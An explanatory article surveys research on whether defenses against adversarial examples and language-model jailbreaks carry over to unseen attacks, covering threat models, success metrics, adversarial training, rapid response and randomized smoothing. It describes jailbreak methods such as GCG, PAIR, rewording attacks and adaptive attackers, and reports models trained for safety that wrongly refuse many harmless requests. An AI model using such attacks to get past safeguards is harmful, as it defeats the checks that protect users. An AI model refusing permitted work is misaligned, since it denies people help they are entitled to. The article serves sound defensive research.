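# Can defenses generalize to attacks the training process never saw?

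## What counts as an unseen attack

A machine-learning system usually works well on inputs that resemble its training data, but an attacker chooses inputs that make it fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of ways to train, filter or monitor a system to withstand them. The standard defense is to collect or generate attacks and train the system on them. But attackers keep inventing new attacks, and the defender has no examples of those to train on. Many researchers have therefore looked for defenses that also work against "unseen" attacks, but they have used "unseen" to mean at least four different things.

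### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

In the best-known early demonstration, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for tiny pixel changes that would make the network mislabel them. The altered images looked unchanged to a person. In one set of examples, the network labeled every altered image "ostrich". The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

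Random noise lowers a network's accuracy far less than changes designed to fool it. In a test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and about half still got the right label. Changes designed to fool a particular network were about a sixteenth as large and reduced its accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why small adversarial changes can have a much larger effect than random ones. The classifier multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every input by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total moves by ε times *n* times the average size of a weight. Because a picture has many pixels, this shift can be large even though no pixel changes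 by more than ε. Random changes mostly cancel out when added together.

The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained or configured it to refuse. Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, is a harmless version. A chatbot is told to keep a password secret, and the player sends messages until the chatbot reveals it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) collected 279,000 attacks from the game. The game suits measurement well because whether an attack worked depends only on whether the player got the password.

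An adversarial image normally has to stay close to the original, because if the changes turned a panda into an actual ostrich, a classifier would be right to label it an ostrich. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to and can be almost any text, so it is much harder to state in advance which jailbreaks a defense should withstand.

### Threat models and two error rates

A threat model states what the attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defense without one makes no proper scientific claim. Either no experiment could refute the claim, or refuting it is trivial, because an attacker with no limits could tamper with the network's weights. A typical threat model for images lets the attacker change each pixel by at most ε, aim for any wrong label, and know everything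 about the network.

For language models, we need to specify the attacker's access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the whole model and can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send queries. Some black-box attackers see the model's numerical scores for possible next words, while others see only the finished text, as an ordinary user does.

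The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of target requests, on which the attacker gets what they wanted. A lot hangs on that "or". Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for repeated tries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

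$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If the chance *p* that a single attempt succeeds is 1%, then at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, even though the attack and the defense are the same.

The success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran one attack method on 150 combinations of request and model. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 successes, while a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4. Many of the replies neither refused nor answered the request. In another experiment, they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, a hundred times each without a jailbreak. The grading model found at least one successful response for half of the requests, so a single refusal was weak evidence of safety.

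Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates support a valid comparison only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which nobody in medicine would accept. Such mismatches are common in published jailbreak comparisons.

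Even a sound attack success rate covers only half of a defense's performance. A filter that refuses every message has a rate of zero and is useless. The missing half is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a defense blocks. Pfister and colleagues combine the two sides in one score:

$$V=(1-\lambda)Q+\lambda R.$$

Here *Q* measures security, for instance as the share of attackers who never get through, and *R* measures usefulness, for instance as the share of ordinary users' sessions that run without a block. The developer chooses λ, the weight on usefulness, between 0 and 1. Refusing everything gives *Q* = 1 and *R* = 0, so it scores 1 − λ. It beats a hypothetical defense that stops 90% of attackers and lets 98% of ordinary sessions finish only if λ is below about 0.09, meaning the developer gives usefulness very little weight. Counting blocks can still make a defense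 look better than it is, because protective instructions inside a model's prompt can make its answers worse without blocking anything, as Pfister and colleagues found.

### The set that decides what "seen" means

Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has altered to make the model fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two opposed players:

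$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

In the formula, *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer for input *x* gets further from the right label *y*. The attacker can change *x* by adding any δ in the allowed set *S*, so the inner maximum is the highest loss an allowed change can cause. The symbol 𝔼 averages that loss over the data *D*, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average as small as possible.

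The maximum matters because training on random changes can leave a network unprotected. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the permitted size, and these networks still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong, about the same as a network with no protection (89.4%). Training on the worst changes they could find brought the error down to 17.9%.

If the trainer could drive the loss close to zero for every change in *S*, no allowed attack would work, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This makes the formula appealing, but it has two weaknesses.

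Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it. They repeatedly change the input a little in the direction that raises the loss, moving it back into *S* whenever it leaves. For several test pictures, Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points, and the searches ended at very similar losses. This is good evidence that the search works, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

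The other weakness is the choice of *S*. If *S* contains every change of at most ε per pixel, it includes strange patterns that no one has ever computed, and a good inner search protects against them. But it excludes fog, which is easy to foresee. Whether an attack counts as "seen" therefore depends much more on the region the training search covered than on which attacks were in the training data. For jailbreaks, no one can define that region as a neat ball around a harmless sentence. In practice, it is determined by whatever prompts and attack generators the developers had available, and its boundaries are unclear.

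*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines unforeseen attacks by comparing *S*, the set of attacks assumed in training, with *T*, the set actually available to the attacker. If *T* lies within *S*, the adversary is foreseen, and the worst loss over *T* cannot exceed the worst loss over *S*. If *T* contains all of *S* and more, the adversary is unforeseen. The worst loss over *T* is then at least as large as the worst loss over *S*, but we can't tell how much larger from the loss over *S* alone.

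Dai and colleagues wanted to define unseen attacks because the term had become vague. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) had used "unforeseen attacks" for attacks absent from a model's training, including artificial fog and snow, and found that existing defenses gave little protection against them. A later defense trained on changes that a measure of visual similarity permits, and its developers reported success against several attacks absent from training. Dai and colleagues point out that this set of changes was the strongest in the whole test and already contained a large part of the others, so training had covered most of what those attacks did.

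### Four grades of unseen attack

A hypothetical filter, with invented numbers, shows how much the meanings of "unseen attack" differ. The filter screens messages to a chatbot that guards a password, as in Gandalf, and its developers trained it on the output of a single automated attack method. Their threat model allows an attacker up to twenty tries per password. Each try is one English message of at most 200 words in a fresh conversation, and the attacker may know how the filter works. The filter blocks 2% of harmless messages. The developers test it on 100 chatbots, each with a different password, and the attack success rate is the share of passwords the attacker obtains.

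*A new input from a known method.* The developers run the same attack generator again, send one new message to each chatbot, and lose 1 password out of 100. These messages were not in the training data, so "tested on unseen attacks" would be true, but only in the weakest sense of "unseen," because the training and test attacks come from the same generator.

An attack can be unseen because it uses *a new method within the same threat model*. A different generator, still writing single English messages of under 200 words, gets 8 passwords. With pictures, the equivalent would be a new search algorithm that finds a harmful change inside *S* that the trainer's search missed. Some defenses come with a certificate, a proof that no input within a stated set can change the system's decision, so a new method inside that set poses no threat to them. Other defenses depend on how thoroughly the training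 covered the set.

*An attack outside the threat model.* Now the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages in one conversation and gets 40 passwords. Carlini and colleagues insist that a result like this "is not a break of the defense", because the defense's developers never claimed it would stop such attacks. They still count it as useful research, and the chatbot's owner has still lost the passwords. A careful experiment at this grade tests the defense on held-out attacks, which the developers keep out of training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, trained image classifiers against changes of bounded size and tested them with 18 of the 20 attack methods in a published suite, leaving out two that were too close to the attacks used in training.

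*An attacker who has studied the defense* knows how the filter works, uses all twenty tries, and changes the next message after each refusal. This attacker gets 95 passwords. Persistence explains some of that, since twenty blind repetitions of the original method, at 1% per try, would get about 18. The rest comes from fitting the attack to the filter. Each try was one short English message, which is within the threat model, so the loss of these 95 passwords refutes the developers' own claim in a way that the loss of the 40 did not.

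### Static tests and adaptive attackers

The 1, the 8 and the 40 came from static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks. The 95 came from an adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defense and changes the attack in response. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to non-adaptive attacks as "necessary but not sufficient", and they see no justification for assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defense. Security engineers have likewise assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the design, and they keep secret only things that are easy to replace, like a key.

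Existing attacks were designed against existing defenses, so a new defense can defeat them by accident. In gradient masking, for example, a defense scrambles the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so they fail. But the harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker who understands why the attacks failed can find them by sending queries and watching the labels. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict how their surroundings will change, applies the same standard: testing a fixed defense against a fixed attack cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defense.

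According to Nasr and colleagues, language model researchers have largely dropped this lesson. Most evaluations reuse old jailbreak prompts or run generic attack software with little compute. When the team adapted its attacks to each of twelve published defenses, its success rate exceeded 90% against most of them.

Static tests have the advantage of being cheap and repeatable. The result of an adaptive test depends on the skill of whoever runs it, and Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable from one defense to the next. A successful adaptive attack proves that the defense can fail, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these attackers did not break it with the time and money they had.

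Researchers disagree about how much time and money attackers should get. Nasr and colleagues give theirs a large computing budget because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to beat. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, see value in testing that closes off many attacks even if it doesn't stop them all, because it can raise the effort required beyond what would-be attackers are able or willing to spend. That may be enough for a service that mostly faces casual attackers, but it probably isn't enough against a determined opponent.

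### Three questions for any defense

A defense is attack-trained if its training data includes attacks, whether fixed in advance or generated during training, and attack-free if it includes none. Every component needs to be checked, because developers may train a model without attacks and then use attacks to train the filter in front of it. Several defenses that their developers present as attack-free are only partly so.

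A certificate is the strongest reason to expect protection against new attacks, but it covers only the attacks in its stated set. Other defenses rely on a proposed mechanism for why the protection should carry over. Between these two, Dai and colleagues prove that moving from *S* to a wider set *T* adds at most a constant times the network's "variation" over *T*, meaning how far its internal features can move when the attacker uses all the changes in *T*. The trainer does not know *T* and cannot measure that movement, so the argument also has to assume that it is related to the movement over *S*. Any argument of this kind needs an assumption linking what the trainer could measure to what the attacker will do, and that assumption is the part to examine.

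A useful account of what new attackers achieved gives their access, effort and success rate, and states whether that rate counts attempts or targets. It also gives the false refusal rate for the same version of the defense, since Vassilev and colleagues ask evaluators to measure competing qualities together. A developer can deploy only one version at a time, so the attack success rate of a strict version that stops nearly every attack should not be paired with the false refusal rate of a lenient version that rarely refuses legitimate requests.

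## Training on known attacks: the baseline

The baseline for a defense that avoids attack examples is the simpler method of training on known attacks. This method gives image classifiers and language models some protection against new attacks, but the amount varies widely by attack, and the training usually lowers accuracy or adds false refusals.

### Image classifiers

Mądry and colleagues generate attacks during training, computing new ones for every batch of pictures because the old ones may no longer work once the network's weights have changed. They propose security against a "first-order adversary", meaning an attacker who relies on gradients, as a natural and broad goal. This goal describes how the attacker searches, but leaves open what happens when the attacker makes a different kind of change to the picture.

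Kang and colleagues tested this with 48 networks, each trained on attacks of one type and strength. The two usual types of training attack are L∞, which can change every pixel by up to ε, and L2, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes and so can change a few pixels a lot. For the main score, the team held out six other attacks, including warped images, changes to the compressed JPEG file, and artificial fog and snow. All six were white-box attacks that used gradients to find the most harmful version. Light snow placed using gradients fooled networks more effectively than heavy random snow.

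Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the team scored each network against specialists:

$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\text{the network's accuracy under attack }A}{\text{best accuracy reached by training on }A\text{ itself}}$$

Both accuracies are sums over six attack strengths. A score of 100 means a network not trained on attack *A* resists it as well as networks that were.

An ordinary network averaged 14 on the six held-out attacks, and the best L2-trained network averaged 50.7. Training on one kind of change therefore gave about half the protection of training on the kind used in the attack. Scores rose substantially for every held-out attack except fog, but accuracy on normal pictures fell from 86.7% to 76.8%.

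Training on stronger attacks could make a defense worse against attacks it hadn't seen. When the team raised the strength of the L∞ training attacks from 4 to 16, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72 to 89, while the average on the held-out attacks fell from 42 to 38. At strength 32, the held-out average fell further, to 32. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would have seen the defense improve steadily for most of that range. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computing power of training on L2 attacks alone and raised the held-out average by only 0.2 points, to 50.9.

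In 2023 Kang and colleagues, now with Max Kaufmann as first author, published a larger version of the test with nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. The benchmark's score is the average accuracy under eight core attacks. For ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, this accuracy was 1.6% after ordinary training, 10.0% after L∞ training and 13.9% after L2 training. L2 training brought a large relative gain, but the network still mislabeled 86% of the attacked pictures. Nearly all the gain was against certain attacks, with accuracy rising from 0% to 39.7% under the JPEG attack but only from 0% to 0.3% under an attack that overlays colored polygons.

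The network with the highest accuracy under unseen attacks in the 2023 comparison had no adversarial training. DINOv2, a large model pretrained on a huge collection of unlabeled images, kept about 27% accuracy under those attacks and 86% on normal pictures, where the L2-trained ResNet-50 reached only 56%. This isn't a fair comparison of training methods, because DINOv2 is much bigger and saw far more data. A more modern network with L∞ training came close under the unseen attacks, at 25.8%, and kept 57% accuracy against L∞ attacks, compared with only 15% for DINOv2. Still, a defender worried about unforeseen changes may gain as much from better general training as from training on attacks.

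Combining the two approaches also worked better than using either alone. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, L∞ training alone gave 37.3% accuracy under unseen attacks, and a method that mixes training images with other images gave 15.0%. Together they gave 45.1%, and accuracy on normal images rose slightly.

### When should protection carry over?

Recall that Dai and colleagues use a network's variation to limit the extra loss when the attacker's set of changes *T* is wider than the training set *S*. To define variation exactly, they split the network into a part *h* that turns the picture into a list of features and a part *g* that turns the features into a label. The variation of *h* over a set of changes *N* is

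$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\right].$$

Here *N*(*x*) contains every version of picture *x* that the attacker may produce. The variation is the greatest distance between the features of two such versions, averaged over pictures. If *L* with a subscript stands for the average worst-case loss over a set, their theorem gives

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

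The constant σ limits how much *g* can magnify a difference in features, and ρ limits how much the loss can magnify a difference in *g*'s output.

To prove the bound, we compare the most damaging version of a picture in *T* with any version in *S*. Both lie in *T*, because *T* contains *S*, so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition. Applying *g* multiplies this difference by at most σ, and applying the loss multiplies the result by at most ρ. Averaging over all pictures gives the bound.

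To link this bound to the known set *S*, the theory assumes an "expansion function" *s*, which converts variation over *S* into a ceiling on variation over *T*:

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)\quad\text{for every feature extractor }h\text{ the trainer might end up with.}$$

The function must increase with its input and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, reducing the variation over known attacks also lowers the upper bound on the variation over unknown attacks.

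The function *s* exists, for example, when *h* is linear and the attacks are L2. If the attacker's changes can be twice as large as those in training, the features can move exactly twice as far, so *s*(*v*) = 2*v*. Dai and colleagues prove that a straight-line function also exists when the two attacks have different types of size limit, provided that *h* doesn't stretch some directions enormously more than others.

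At the other extreme, suppose *S* contains only the unaltered picture. The variation over *S* is then zero for every network, robust or not, so it gives the trainer no information about *T*. No expansion function exists unless something else restricts the choice of network. Any proof that a defense works without training on altered inputs would therefore have to rely on such a restriction or on some other kind of argument.

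Nobody has proved that a suitable function exists for real neural networks. Dai and colleagues measured the variation of 315 saved versions of a small network over pairs of *S* and *T*, and for every pair, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This result is encouraging for the L∞ and L2 attacks of various sizes that they paired, but it provides little evidence about fog.

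They also turned the theory into a training method by adding a penalty on variation over *S* to the usual loss. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on L2 attacks had 0.8% accuracy under an image-warping attack without the penalty and 34.4% with it. The penalty also raised accuracy from 0.3% to 11.8% against an attacker who could choose the best of several attack types for each picture. But it lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 88.5% to 85.2%, and from 85.9% to 72.7% in a larger network trained on L∞ attacks. They acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss well.

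Kang and colleagues tested the variation penalty separately in the 2023 benchmark. On a subset of the pictures, adding it to training based on visual similarity raised accuracy under unseen attacks from 26.2% to 29.5%, so the penalty helps only a little against attacks its inventors didn't choose.

### Continuous adversarial training

Mądry's loop needs a fresh attack for every training example at every step. This is practical for pictures because the trainer can follow the gradient directly. Text is harder because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is nothing halfway between one token and another. An attacker therefore has to search through an enormous number of token combinations.

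R2D2, an early attempt to train language models this way, ran such a search during training. It used a white-box attack called GCG, which takes about 2,570 evaluations of the model for a single attack. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid searching for text altogether. A model's first step is to convert each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and these numbers can change by any amount. Their method, continuous adversarial training, adds a small perturbation δ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. It takes ten gradient steps to find the δ that makes a particular harmful answer most likely, and then trains the model to resist it. (Latent adversarial training does something similar in the model's deeper layers.)

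The training loss has three parts:

$$-\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log p(\text{harmful answer}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p(\text{good answer}\mid x_u)$$

Lowering the first two terms makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely when the model reads the perturbed request *x* + δ. The third term uses an ordinary request *x*ᵤ and keeps the model helpful. Without a term like this, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

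On one graphics processor, updating the weights for a single batch took about 26 minutes with R2D2 and about 3 seconds with continuous training. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation as continuous training.

Almost none of the perturbed embeddings correspond to real tokens, so the model trains against inputs that no user could type. A real jailbreak may differ from the original request in length and in every word, which puts it well outside the small region around that request. In Dai's terms, the training set *S* and the attacker's set *T* barely overlap, so the theorem doesn't apply. The transfer from embeddings to text is therefore an empirical finding. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain the transfer using the theory of how models learn a task from examples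 in the prompt.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that the transfer happens. They trained five small open models and attacked them with GCG and two other automated methods, using 40 harmful requests. Average resistance rose for every model, although PAIR, an attack that needs only black-box access, still often succeeded against two of them. The perturbations probably caused the improvement, because in a control experiment a model fine-tuned in the same way without them became no more robust.

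They also found that most harmful requests in the training data were commands, and that the trained models learned to react to the grammar. R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but answered requests in a different style, whether or not they were harmful. Multiple-choice knowledge tests hid the problem because they usually run without chat formatting, and the model refused mainly in chats. A model can therefore keep its test scores and still be nearly useless in conversation.

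### Adding perturbations to attack prompts

*MixAT* (2025) retested continuous training with more attacks and got much worse results. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, PAIR succeeded on 67.5% of requests without any defense and on 70% after continuous training. Another black-box attack succeeded on 47.5% both times. The training reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but gave no protection against the other two attacks.

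The two teams' results for PAIR also conflict. On Zephyr, another small open model, Xhonneux and colleagues reported 40% success against R2D2 and 10% against continuous training. *MixAT* reports nearly the reverse, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the released continuous-training model. Both teams used the first 40 requests from the same benchmark, so the attack settings, the formatting or the judging must differ. Neither ranking deserves much confidence until someone identifies the difference.

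MixAT itself changes where the perturbations start. It takes reworded harmful requests from an existing attack called PAP and then perturbs their embeddings. If *R*(*x*) is the set of rewordings of a request, the training set of attacks is

$$S_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

By default, half the training batches start from rewordings and half from plain requests. Starting from rewordings is meant to move the small region of perturbations to a part of the space where attacks occur.

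The team ran a set of attacks on each of 40 harmful requests and measured the "at least one" attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. This is a much better measure than the average over attacks, since a real attacker can try several. The false refusal rates below come from testing the same trained models on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect models that refuse too readily.

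| Model | At-least-one attack success: undefended / continuous training / MixAT | False refusals on XSTest: undefended / continuous training / MixAT |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% / 67.5% / 15% | 1% / 50% / 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% / 82.5% / 25% | 2% / 52% / 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% / 92.5% / 15% | 1% / 48% / 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% / 82.5% / 7.5% | 1% / 58% / 53% |

The main claim is that MixAT brings the rate below 20%, compared with over 50% for earlier defenses. This holds for three of the four models. On Llama 3, the rate is 25% with MixAT and 40% for a released model with latent adversarial training, a difference of six requests out of 40. The released model wrongly refuses fewer XSTest requests, 36% compared with MixAT's 60%, so which is better depends on how much the developer minds false refusals.

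The refusals are the main drawback. XSTest is deliberately difficult, and MixAT's Llama model refused a smaller share (15%) of a set of plainer harmless commands. But its score on a test of conversational quality also fell from 73 to 56 out of 100. Its score on a standard knowledge test barely changed. This would be a serious loss for a general assistant.

Even so, the defense did generalize. Training used attack prompts only from PAP, so PAP's zero success rate in the test is weak evidence of generalization. PAIR, GCG, a collection of human-written jailbreaks and two other automated attacks were held out. On Llama 3, PAIR's success rate fell from 67.5% to 2.5%, and that of the human-written jailbreaks fell from 82.5% to zero. GCG remained the weak point, with a 22.5% success rate. The automated attacks adjust their prompts to the target model, but nobody redesigned them to defeat MixAT,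 so the results don't show how it would perform against an adaptive attacker.

Training on either kind of attack alone works less well. Training only on PAP's rewordings left at least one successful attack for 70% of requests on Llama 3, and training only on perturbations left 82.5%. Alternating between the two, without ever adding a perturbation to a reworded request, gave 37.5%. Mądry's practice of generating attacks during training also mattered. When the team instead computed all the attacks in advance on the original model, MixAT's rate on Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%.

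Adding some GCG attacks to the training reduced the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 25% to 15%, but raised the estimated cost of a run from about $8 to $64. A large developer could easily afford either. However, GCG had been the most successful held-out attack, and training on it makes it a known one. The training data will still not include the next attack method.

*Steering Beyond the Support*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses no jailbreak prompts. It searches for directions in a model's activations that imitate the effect of a jailbreak, then trains the defense on these simulated states. This method and the pure form of continuous training are both borderline cases between attack-free and attack-trained, because they need no known jailbreaks but still generate attacks on the model's internal numbers.

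### Are new jailbreaks really new?

MixAT's success against held-out attacks would make sense if jailbreaks had a lot in common. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh et al., 2026) hypothesizes that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of "adversarial skills" from older ones. If so, a defender who knows these skills can train on many combinations of them without having to predict the next attack.

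They examined 32 papers on jailbreaks published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills in each attack and compressed them into a "dictionary" of basic ones, for which language models wrote readable descriptions. The test by date is to build the dictionary from earlier attacks and see how well it accounts for later ones. In dictionary learning generally, this means representing the new item as a list of numbers *a* and looking for weights *z* such that

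$$a\approx Dz,\quad\text{with most entries of }z\text{ equal to zero.}$$

The columns of *D* are the known skills. If a few of them closely reproduce *a*, the new attack is a mixture of known skills. If the fit is poor, the attack contains something new.

Dabas and colleagues report that a few earlier skills accounted well for unseen attacks, and that the fit steadily improved as the dictionary covered more skills. The improvement is the weaker evidence, because a bigger dictionary tends to fit almost anything better. The good fit from a few skills is stronger evidence, but it would mean little if the same dictionary could also reproduce ordinary harmless prompts from a few skills.

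A defense built on the hypothesis tests it more directly. The defense trains a model on varied combinations of skills instead of on separate attacks. This substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including some that unfold over several messages, and kept false refusals low. Covering more skills mattered more than adding data, as the hypothesis predicts. This also fits the image results, where training on stronger versions of the same attack eventually did harm.

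Even a defender who knew every skill would have many combinations to cover. If there were 30 skills, for example, they would make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. A defender can train on a sample of these and hope that the model learns the general pattern, but an adaptive attacker needs only one combination on which it fails. Published papers may also make attacks look more alike than they are, because researchers build on each other's work and a criminal who finds an original attack has no reason to publish it.

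*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) offers some support by comparing models' activations on different types of jailbreak. It extracted a direction, or "jailbreak vector", from a single type and used it to weaken other types that had little in common with the first in meaning. It also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. This similarity differs from the shared skills in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, because two attacks could share no skills and still suppress the same signal. Either kind of similarity would help explain why training on some jailbreaks protects against others.

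*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* automates the attacker's side of the recombination. It uses a language model to extract the key ideas from a large collection of jailbreak papers, prepares a "Meta-Attacker" with those ideas, and then trains the attacker and a defender against each other. After one round, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against one published defense, and its attacks transferred to a second with 57% success. This fits the recombination hypothesis, but it also shows that attacks built from published ideas can still beat defenses that were meant to generalize.

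### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes watching for new jailbreaks and retraining as soon as one appears, instead of relying on a defense to hold against every attack. The paper notes that attackers publicly broke one leading defense within hours of its release.

The researchers tested the idea on three language models, each with a filter that reads incoming messages. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six black-box jailbreak strategies. One example is very little to train on, so they had another language model write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, a step they call "proliferation". They then retrained the filter on the imitations and on ordinary conversations.

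The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 against new attempts using the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 against modified versions of those strategies. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Without them, the retrained filter let through an average of 12% of attacks across the two tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

The false refusal rate barely rose, partly because the team set the filter's threshold to match its original refusal rate. They suspect the filter also benefited from training on ordinary conversations from the same source they used to measure refusals. A filter facing a different mix of users might do worse.

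The 240-fold figure is for new inputs from a known method, the weakest grade of unseen attack. The 15-fold figure is for variants, such as the same strategy with a different encoding. Peng and colleagues call these variants "out-of-distribution", which is accurate but easy to misread. The experiment tested no strategies beyond the six the filter had seen, so it doesn't measure how the filter would perform against a new kind of jailbreak. When one first appears, the developer still depends on whatever protection carries over from earlier training.

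Rapid response also depends on noticing the attack. The experiment assumes that the developer can identify a harmful answer after the model has sent it, but not in time to stop it. Suppose attackers obtain 200 harmful answers a day with a new jailbreak, and detection and retraining take three days. They will have 600 answers before the filter improves. This may be tolerable if each answer does slight damage, or if misuse requires a long series of exchanges. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be tolerable when a single answer can directly cause serious harm. They also warn that attackers who know how the response system works may be able to design attacks that evade it, a possibility their experiment didn't test.

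## Randomized smoothing: voting over noisy copies of the input

Unlike rapid response, which needs at least one example of each new jailbreak, randomized smoothing needs no attack examples. It makes many copies of an input, changes each copy at random, and takes a vote on the model's outputs. For images, the vote comes with a certificate that covers every attack below a certain size, including attacks nobody has invented. Smoothing methods for text have guarantees that cover much less.

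### How the vote works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from any image classifier *f* and labels a picture in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, shifting every color value by a random amount with standard deviation σ.
2. Run *f* on each copy.
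3. Return the label that *f* gave most often, or abstain if no label is clearly ahead.

An ordinary classifier isn't trained on such grainy pictures, so the team trained *f* on noisy pictures with their correct labels, without including any attacks. Goodfellow's noise-trained networks still got most attacked digits wrong, so noisy training data alone gives little protection. Smoothing also adds noise when the classifier is in use, and this noise is far larger than the attacks it must stop. A small adversarial change moves the picture to a precise spot where *f* fails. Heavy noise scatters the copies over a wide area around the picture, so the attacker's small shift hardly changes where they land.

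### The certified radius

Suppose *f* gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability *p*, and treat all other labels as a single rival with probability 1 − *p*. Cohen and colleagues prove that the winning label stays the same for every change to the picture whose L2 length is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. If *p* rises to 0.99, it grows to about 1.16. (A sharper version of the formula uses the runner-up's own probability instead of 1 − *p*.)

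To see why this holds, suppose the attacker adds a change δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies then shifts by δ. All we know about *f* is that it gave the winning label to a share *p* of the original cloud, so we look for the classifier that fits this fact and loses the most votes when the cloud moves. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes for the old label falls to

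$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than *R*. In the example with *p* = 0.9, a change of length 0.5 leaves the old label at least 61% of the votes. A change of length 0.7 could cut its share to 45%.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found δ, so a new search algorithm, a faster computer or full knowledge of the defense makes no difference inside the radius. The certificate doesn't cover changes longer than the radius, because for any such change there is a classifier with exactly the same vote share whose label flips. A real network may keep the same label beyond the radius, but we can't determine this from the votes.

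The radius is also small compared with many natural changes. On a color scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. Adding artificial fog that lightens every color value in a 224 × 224 picture by 0.1 is a change of length about 39.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a value that *p* almost certainly exceeds. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and computing one for an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can't certify a radius beyond about 4σ.

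Labeling a picture without certifying it is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, although the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit this. A change just inside the radius can't flip the true majority, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier usually abstains.

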